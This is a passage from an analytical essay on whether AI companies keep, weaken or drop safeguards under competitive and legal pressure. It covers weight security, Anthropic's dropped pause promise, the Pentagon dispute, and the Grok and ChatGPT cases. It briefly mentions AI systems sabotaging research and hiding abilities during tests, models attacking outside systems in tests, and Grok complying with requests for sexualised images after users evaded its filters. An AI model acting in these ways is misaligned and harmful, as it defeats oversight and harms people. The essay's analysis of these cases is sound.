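|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary office and cloud security | Little |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Industry best practice everywhere, with weights only on servers | Security staff, training and outside reviews |
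| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, through software that resists copying | Researchers lose direct access to weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data | Slower research, and perhaps redesigned data centres |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, with supervised access for everyone | New hardware, and longer outages when something breaks |

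From SL3 upwards, much of the burden on a company is lost working time. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so capping the transfer speed gives staff time to notice a theft. A thief could copy two terabytes in under half an hour at 10 gigabits per second, but it would take more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. Some experts thought a company could impose such limits without much disruption, while others expected severe harm to legitimate work. Anthropic has introduced such limits and reports that doing so also forced it to learn how data leaves its systems.

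RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026 and is meant to limit how much this level of security reduces productivity.

### How much security a developer would buy for itself

Suppose a theft would cost a developer $4 billion through lost sales and a lost lead over competitors. If the developer spends $200 million a year on security, the chance of a theft that year is 5%, and each doubling of the budget halves that chance. A developer that doesn't care about misuse will increase spending until another dollar saves it only a dollar. It therefore stops at $200 million, where spending another $1 million would cut the chance of theft by about 0.025 percentage points and its expected loss by about $1 million.

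The best budget for everyone rises with the harm that the thief would do to outsiders.

| Harm to outsiders | Best budget for everyone | Chance of theft at that budget | Developer's $200m as a share of that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200m | 5% | 100% |
| $12bn | $400m | 2.5% | 50% |
| $60bn | $800m | 1.25% | 25% |

If a theft would cause $12 billion of harm to others, the developer bears a quarter of the loss but still buys half the ideal security, because the early spending reduces expected losses the most. Spending another $200 million would reduce expected losses by $400 million, but only $100 million of that saving would go to the developer.

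The gap can be wider when security comes in large steps. Suppose that moving from SL3 to SL4 costs $500 million a year, mostly in slower research, and cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would again do $12 billion of harm to others, the move prevents $800 million in expected losses, but only $200 million of that would fall on the developer, so the developer stays at SL3. In a close race, slower research would cost the developer even more.

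The developer's own loss also depends on who the thief is. A rival that sells a copy takes more customers from the developer than a gang that uses one for fraud does. An old model may be worth almost nothing to a developer that has replaced it, but a thief could still misuse it. A rival may also catch up without stealing weights because, as RAND notes in a later report, research know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads. The developer's private motive to protect weights is therefore strongest for its newest models and against commercial spies. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

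### What companies promise

AI companies' public promises mostly do not cover theft by the most capable states. The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's May 2025 policy was meant to stop theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods, but not by states that target Anthropic specifically. Even so, the company expected the standard to require work from 5% to 10% of its employees.

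METR's collection shows what the other companies had promised by December 2025. xAI said its security was good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor". OpenAI listed practices such as layered defences, restricted access and audits, but did not say which attackers they should stop. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which explicitly allows the company's own costs to limit security.

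Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to recommend SL2 for models that could help people build biological or chemical weapons, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate such research. This order gives the most protection to the models most valuable to a competitor, as one would expect if commercial loss set the level, but there is also a public-safety argument for it. The weapons threshold concerns attackers with low to medium resources, who are probably poor hackers, whereas a state might go to great lengths to steal an automated AI researcher.

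Google DeepMind added that the whole field would have to adopt SL4. If only one company accepted slower research, it would fall behind, and its precautions would achieve less if thieves could steal a similar model from a rival.

Outsiders can check little of this. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a security researcher says that companies don't publicly state which security level they have reached, so it has to be estimated. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned independent tests of its security but promised to share the findings only with management. It also planned a roughly yearly outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures, not of whether they worked. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help thieves. But it also prevents customers from rewarding better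 security, so most of a company's private motive to protect its weights has to come from fear of theft.

### Anthropic's exception for insiders

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious danger, and SL3 is meant to stop them. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its own ASL-3 standard, which until then had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

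Anthropic explained that the standard addressed two dangers. The first was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic thought this threat depended on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's filters) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so employee theft added little to the risk. The second danger was that AI systems doing research inside the company might sabotage it, which generally requires no theft.

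A critic could reply that a single employee could give everyone an unguarded copy by posting the weights online. Someone leaked a leading Meta model in 2023, and RAND points out that such a leak is irreversible. A company can, by contrast, fix a jailbreak once it discovers it. Anthropic's argument is stronger if jailbreaks are so much more common than thefts that stopping a few thefts would hardly change the total risk.

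Anthropic's explanation also concerns only danger to the public. The company still had a commercial reason to watch its staff. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Anthropic may therefore have narrowed its promise without relaxing its controls. When it first applied ASL-3 later in May 2025, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

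Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and began publishing a roadmap of safety goals. According to Blockchain News, these include ambitious research projects on information security and complete records of critical development work, which AI would search for signs of insider threats. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had launched the research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It also publishes regular risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, provides for outside experts to review them, which could tell outsiders more about the company's security than the earlier check on procedures did.

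### Copying a model through its answers

The best-documented copying of AI models in 2025 and 2026 was done through distillation, in which a company sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without stealing any weights. The lack of publicly known weight thefts is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

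In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation. The agencies say these companies had taken billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models since late 2024, using resellers that hid their identity and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared by teams of developers. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data.

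The accusation may well be broadly right, but some details look unreliable. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until late September 2025. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

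Distillation, which means training a copy on a model's answers, takes away the developer's lead much as weight theft does. It can also harm the public, because the copier can leave refusals out of the training data. But the copy's quality is limited by the answers it was trained on, whereas stolen weights reproduce the model exactly.

Developers have a strong commercial reason to act against the copying of their models. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused Chinese companies of such copying early in 2026. xAI had already promised measures against large-scale copying of its models' written reasoning, which it considers a cheap way to reproduce advanced abilities. The agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they learn with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers could also harm honest customers who look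 suspicious, so a company has to weigh the risk of losing customers' trust against the risk of losing its secrets.

In October 2024, Anthropic removed protection against distillation from the security standard for its less dangerous models, on the grounds that their abilities had not reached harmful levels. This change fits the commercial explanation poorly, because rivals could still profit from copying those models. However, Anthropic may have kept defending them for its own benefit without publicly promising to.

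### Companies that publish their weights

Some developers let anyone download their weights. RAND notes that securing any particular copy then has no value. Such a company may still want to keep its research methods secret, but someone who copies the published model takes nothing from the company. If the company withheld its next model because the model was dangerous, the main beneficiaries would be other people. The company would give up whatever it hoped to gain by publishing, such as improvements from outside programmers.

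Publishing weights can also benefit the public. Researchers can study an open model closely, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to the developer. Supporters published an open letter on the importance of such models in 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the safety risks and says researchers think open models are helping China close the gap with the United States. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish weights, so abilities copied from a closed American model can end up in a model that anyone can download and retrain.

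Under the hypothesis, a company in this position will publish even a dangerous model if competition is strong enough. In the framework that METR quotes, Meta promised instead to restrict a high-risk model to a core research team, and to stop developing a critical-risk model if it couldn't make the model safer. But Meta applies the critical rating only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Once a rival publishes a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the attack, so Meta could publish it without breaking that part of its promise.

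## What AI companies have kept, weakened and dropped

Meta's clause about models that "uniquely enable" an attack comes from its safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published rules for handling the most severe risks from its models. The company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. If a model has one, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it, or in extreme cases before training it further. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with frameworks by October 2025.

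Companies often revise these frameworks, and some publish a log of the changes. Comparing versions shows which promises a company was still willing to make as competition grew. The table lists the main changes, except those to weight security. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI come mostly from the companies' own documents, and the rest come from Williams and colleagues. The last column gives the result of the removal test.

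| Company and date | Change | Result | Stated reason | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Weakened | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | Company and others |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Strengthened | Progress could outrun safety testing | Others |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Broader right to relax safeguards if a rival lacks them | Weakened | The added risk would be small | Others |
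| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Promise to pause whatever rivals do | Dropped | One company's pause could make the world less safe | Others, including rivals |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Filters against biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Part of its plans whatever rivals do | Others |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Regular public risk reports, some with outside review | Strengthened | Accountability | Others |
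| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Tests of persuasive ability | Dropped from the framework | Harm does not meet its definition of severe | Others |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Nuclear and radiological risks moved to a research list | Weakened | Weapons need scarce material and secret knowledge | Others |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | New right to relax safeguards if a rival lacks them | Weakened | A rival's release limits what OpenAI's safeguards achieve | Others |
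| OpenAI, Aug 2026 | Isolation and monitoring of models during training | Strengthened | The Hugging Face attack and a new model's hacking ability | Company and others |
| Google DeepMind, Feb 2025 | Adoption of its protocols may depend on the rest of the field | Weakened | No detailed reason | Others |
| Google DeepMind, Sept 2025 | That line removed, but a narrower one kept for security | Partly restored | No detailed reason | Company and others |
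| Meta, Feb 2025 | First framework, with thresholds that depend on other models | New | No detailed reason | Others |
| xAI, by Oct 2025 | First framework | New | None recorded | Company and others |

Most of these safeguards protect people outside the company, because the frameworks are about catastrophes. A company doesn't need to promise publicly that it will protect itself, for example by stopping an agent from emptying the company's bank account. The record therefore can't show directly whether safeguards that protect the company last longer, but it can show why some safeguards for outsiders survived and others did not.

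In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI weakened some safeguards and strengthened others. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when it stopped testing for it separately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It kept a ban on using its products for political campaigning. OpenAI also made AI that improves itself a separate category and began research into models that hide their abilities during tests.

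### The promise to pause

In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other companies did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the company accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

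Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total danger depends on several developers. If one pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the policy argues, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

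The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model able to fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
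- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race against even one careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic has promised to delay mainly when Δw is low because the company is far ahead or its rivals are also being careful. It clarified in April that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it has not promised to.

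Critics say that Anthropic broke its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless, and asks why any other company would make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for helping to create the race that Anthropic cited. He told Axios that they had spent years stalling broad regulation instead of pushing to turn their voluntary promises into law.

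Anthropic is right about the limits of acting alone. In Gan's model, one lab that slows to a safe pace reduces risk by only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. But that is still a large benefit, and the model does not support the stronger claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe. That claim depends on how much good a careful company does by staying at the frontier, which the model leaves out and Anthropic did not quantify. Any developer that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals could make the same argument.

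Anthropic also paused without the promise. Later in 2026 it suspended training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models had attacked outside systems during tests. It had a more immediate reason to stop than a rule about future dangers, because the failures were its own and had already happened.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival

OpenAI wrote competition into its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for its own models. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

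- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) read the clause as allowing OpenAI to release even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. If a rival's filter stops 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stops 95%, OpenAI could weaken its filter to 51% and still be more protective than the rival. It would then let through 49 of every 100 dangerous requests instead of 5. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

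Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies weigh risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon do so only implicitly, by comparing their models with tools already available. xAI is not on the list.

Anthropic broadened its clause over time. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have argued for American regulation to bring the total risk back down. Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025 when it removed its broadest statement, though it can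 still lower security for a model that can do little more than less secure public models.

The reasoning behind these clauses resembles Kunreuther and Heal's model of airline security, in which an airline gains less from keeping out one bomb if another can arrive in luggage transferred from a different airline. A terrorist who can already use an unfiltered model elsewhere gains little when a second company drops its filter. The argument is much weaker for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a missing protection leads to serious harm for one user in 100,000 each year. A rival with 10 million users that lacks the protection would cause 100 cases a year, and a company with 200 million users that then dropped it too would add 2,000.

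To apply such a clause correctly, a company must also know what its rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how much the total risk would rise. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic could not tell for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold when it released the model in 2025. Rivals' models are even harder to judge, because outsiders cannot see some safeguards and companies may exaggerate what their models can do.

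Williams and colleagues expect errors to spread in two ways. One careless release could lead several companies to relax their safeguards at once, or each company could accept a small increase in risk that seems harmless until the increases add up. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

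Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. These limits have a low private share, so the hypothesis predicts that a company under pressure would give them up early.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

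Besides the refusal, the department's case rested on claims by one of its officials, Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which Michael took as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

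OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told staff that the company shared Anthropic's red lines, and that about 70 employees signed a letter of solidarity with Anthropic.

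OpenAI accepted a contract term allowing "all lawful purposes" but kept some technical control. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and does not install models on devices such as drones, where they could guide a weapon by themselves. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) records that on 2 March the company added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans. Critics told Axios that the agreement still leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance. OpenAI therefore kept some limits on military use, but they rely more on existing law and the company's filters than on its right to refuse.

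Anthropic challenged the government's decision in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws:

- On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
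- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the law as covering any supplier able to make a product fail the military, whatever the supplier's motives. In its words, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant sabotage and deception, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI could face that choice, since it too can change how its models behave.

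The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

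Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in sales and hurt its standing with investors before a planned stock market listing, Reuters reported. The company may not have expected losses this large. OpenAI's earlier contract for unclassified work was worth $200 million, so losing a Pentagon contract might have looked affordable, and no American company had faced such a designation for a dispute like this. Anthropic also benefited somewhat, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal. Still, Anthropic has kept the limits through nine months of litigation, and the losses it would bear from removing them don't easily explain why.

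Competition instead affected which supplier the customer chose. The Pentagon replaced a company that would not accept its terms with one that would accept most of them. A safeguard can therefore become less common across a market even if the company that believes in it never weakens it, and a study of one company's policies would miss this.

### What companies kept or added

The same policy that ended Anthropic's promise to pause kept its filters against biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic promised to keep filters at least as robust as its first "constitutional classifiers", the AI systems that screen requests and answers for signs of weapons work. It also still rewards outsiders who find ways around them. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic's two newest models are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against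 cyber and biological misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards during the summer. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached its "Critical" level for hacking. It then put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards. Automated monitors now check training runs in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and describes "great cost and delays" from the new security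 rules.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It suspended many workloads but let some Astra training continue where the new controls were in place. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether those controls satisfied the rule. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any such training run before continuing it.

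Both companies also give outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

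Embedded evaluators mostly protect the public and rivals. They may spot a fault that would have embarrassed the company, but they may also publish it. They could also warn rivals quickly, and restraint depends partly on quick warning in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

### Customers, reputation, law or conviction

Few customers have reason to demand a filter against biological weapons, so customer demand is a weak explanation for why Anthropic wanted one. But offering Mythos to vetted researchers makes the filter cheaper to keep, because Anthropic can apply it to the public without losing its most demanding customers.

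Reputation is a more convincing motive. An attack traced to Claude would especially damage Anthropic, which sells itself on safety and is preparing to list its shares. Williams and colleagues note that such companies may also earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and recruits. OpenAI announced its new controls within weeks of a public failure, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company described them as part of a broader tightening. OpenAI also had a direct interest in the controls, because a model with Critical hacking ability could attack the company's own infrastructure. Its framework lists this danger alongside attacks on military and industrial systems.

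Legal duties and the White House Accord may explain some of the reporting and outside access. Both announcements about embedded evaluators came within two months of the accord, so the companies may have wanted to shape official requirements before they became stricter. But a company trying only to satisfy officials probably would not have fought the Pentagon at the same time.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is the best evidence that a company has kept safeguards out of conviction. It refused because it believed that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The limit on weapons also serves the company's commercial interest, since a supplier might share the blame for a weapon that killed the wrong people. The limit on surveillance protects almost nobody but the public. Staff opinion may have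 mattered too, as the letter from OpenAI's employees suggests, and a company that needs scarce researchers has a selfish reason to respect their convictions.

### How far to trust the record

A company can do more or less than it promised in its framework. In a review of its framework's first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other rounds, which could make a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal. OpenAI had long monitored its most dangerous training runs, but until August 2026 it did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. But OpenAI kept studying persuasion even after removing it from its framework.

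The five companies are also not independent cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it had modelled some of its reports on Anthropic's and drawn on Meta's framework for its criteria. When several companies adopt similar clauses about rivals within months of one another, some may be copying. Most of the evidence also concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that compete closely and watch each other's announcements. There is much less on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

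News coverage makes the record look worse than it is, because the press reports when a safeguard is dropped but not when one stays in place. Newspapers and even a gaming website covered the dropping of the promise to pause. Company announcements have the opposite bias, because companies publicise the safeguards they add but may cut the staff or computing power behind them without telling anyone.

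### Private share or price

The table below compares the main cases. The first four safeguards in it rated low, or belong to a type that rated low, when judged only by who would bear the loss.

| Safeguard | Private share | Price to the company | Role of rivals | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause | Low | Could lose the race | Anthropic cited them as the reason | Dropped |
| Misuse filters | Low | Computing power and some lost sales, little delay | Clauses allow relaxation | Kept or tightened |
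| Limits on military use | Low | Billions, by Anthropic's account | OpenAI took the work | Kept by Anthropic, looser at OpenAI |
| Tests of persuasion | Low | Small | None stated | Dropped from the framework |
| Embedded evaluators | Low | Staff time and possible embarrassment | None stated | Added |
| Isolation and monitoring in training | Middling | About 20% more computing power, and delays | None stated | Added |

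The share of a safeguard's benefit that goes to the company does not distinguish the safeguards that survived from those that disappeared. Anthropic revised its promise to pause and its misuse filters in the same document on the same day, and both mainly protect other people. The filters use computing power and turn away some customers, but the company can still launch on schedule. If it paused, it could lose its place at the frontier, and the benefit to the world would depend heavily on whether its rivals stopped too. The burden on the company and the dependence on rivals explain well what happened to these two safeguards.

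Cost and competition explain less in other cases. Persuasion tests were cheap, and OpenAI dropped them for reasons unrelated to any rival. Anthropic has kept its military limits even though they have proved extremely expensive and a rival was ready to take its place. OpenAI's new training controls take computing power and time, but the company may have accepted this partly because they protect its own systems as well as everyone else's.

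The record also includes too few safeguards that mostly protect the company itself to show whether they last longer than equally burdensome ones that mostly protect others. A clearer test would come if a competitor released a model with Astra's hacking ability and no filters. OpenAI's clause would then allow the company to weaken a safeguard that mostly protects outsiders, and the company would have to announce that it had done so.

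## What happens when law moves the loss to the operator

When courts or regulators make an operator pay for harm to other people, the hypothesis predicts that the operator will strengthen the safeguards protecting those people, but only to the extent that it has to pay. Comparing safeguards before and after such a change can test this only roughly. Lawsuits and investigations usually coincide with bad publicity, which also costs the operator money, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of law.

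### ChatGPT and users in distress

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They later alleged that OpenAI had weakened a safeguard in 2024 by replacing an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to stay in them. OpenAI denies that it caused the death.

| Date | OpenAI's change | What else happened |
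|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Reminders to take breaks, and a promise to detect distress better | Press reports of users with delusions |
| 26 August | Admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations | The Raines' lawsuit |
| 29 September | Parental controls, with alerts about signs of acute distress | A federal inquiry and a Senate hearing earlier that month |
| 27 October | A model update that OpenAI said cut poor answers in crises by 65% to 80% | A new California law on companion chatbots two weeks earlier |
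| January 2026 | Software that estimates users' ages and applies limits for teenagers | Seven more lawsuits in November |

OpenAI introduced the parental controls five weeks after the Raines sued, which fits the hypothesis. But it had started work on user distress before the lawsuit, and the press, Congress and the courts were all pressing it to do more.

Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post got around the first controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Estimating users' ages closes part of that gap because it doesn't depend on a parent linking the right account. In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI would relax its restrictions for adults because they had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people. OpenAI was thus tightening the safeguard for the users most likely to bring lawsuits while loosening it for paying adults who found it annoying.

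### Grok and sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The people in the photographs bore the harm. X had its highest engagement ever during four days of the surge, according to its head of product, who did not mention the images.

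Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself (RTTNews, *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*). Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. On 8 January X restricted image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Malaysia and Indonesia then blocked access, and on 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of people to show them in revealing clothing. Musk initially defended users' right to generate whatever was legal, and Social Media Today attributes the change to the threat of regional bans.

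The limits were strongest where regulators were paying attention. They covered the public account on X, but Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still made sexual content in private. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X also promised to stop Grok more generally from generating images of real people in revealing clothing, but only where such images are illegal. An operator that added safeguards only to avoid penalties would set about the same limits.

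Later tests showed how far the safeguard held.

- In February, nine reporters tried prompts on the private chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable ones, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*.
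- In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women made with Grok. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) explains that users got past the filters with veiled descriptions.
- In October, Ofcom still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. X had by then closed a separate gap that let users who hadn't verified their age see pornography, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* records that it did so as soon as the regulator raised the matter.

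The law alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI, Google and Meta were under the same laws but had better filters and refused to make the images. These rivals may have worried more about their reputations, or thought the images were wrong.

The cost to Grok's owner has since grown. *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok, and that two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November. xAI has also tried to move the loss to a user. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). An operator facing a new legal cost can also fight the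 law instead of improving the safeguard. xAI later went to court and blocked a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools before it took effect, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (gen-ai.news, 2026).

### Diesel trucks without pollution controls

American law has long banned the removal of pollution controls from vehicles. Yet in November 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that owners had removed them from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade, or 15% of the trucks built with them. The agency expected these trucks to release over 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides during their lifetimes, the same amount as adding 9 million trucks with working controls to the roads. The estimate excludes larger trucks.

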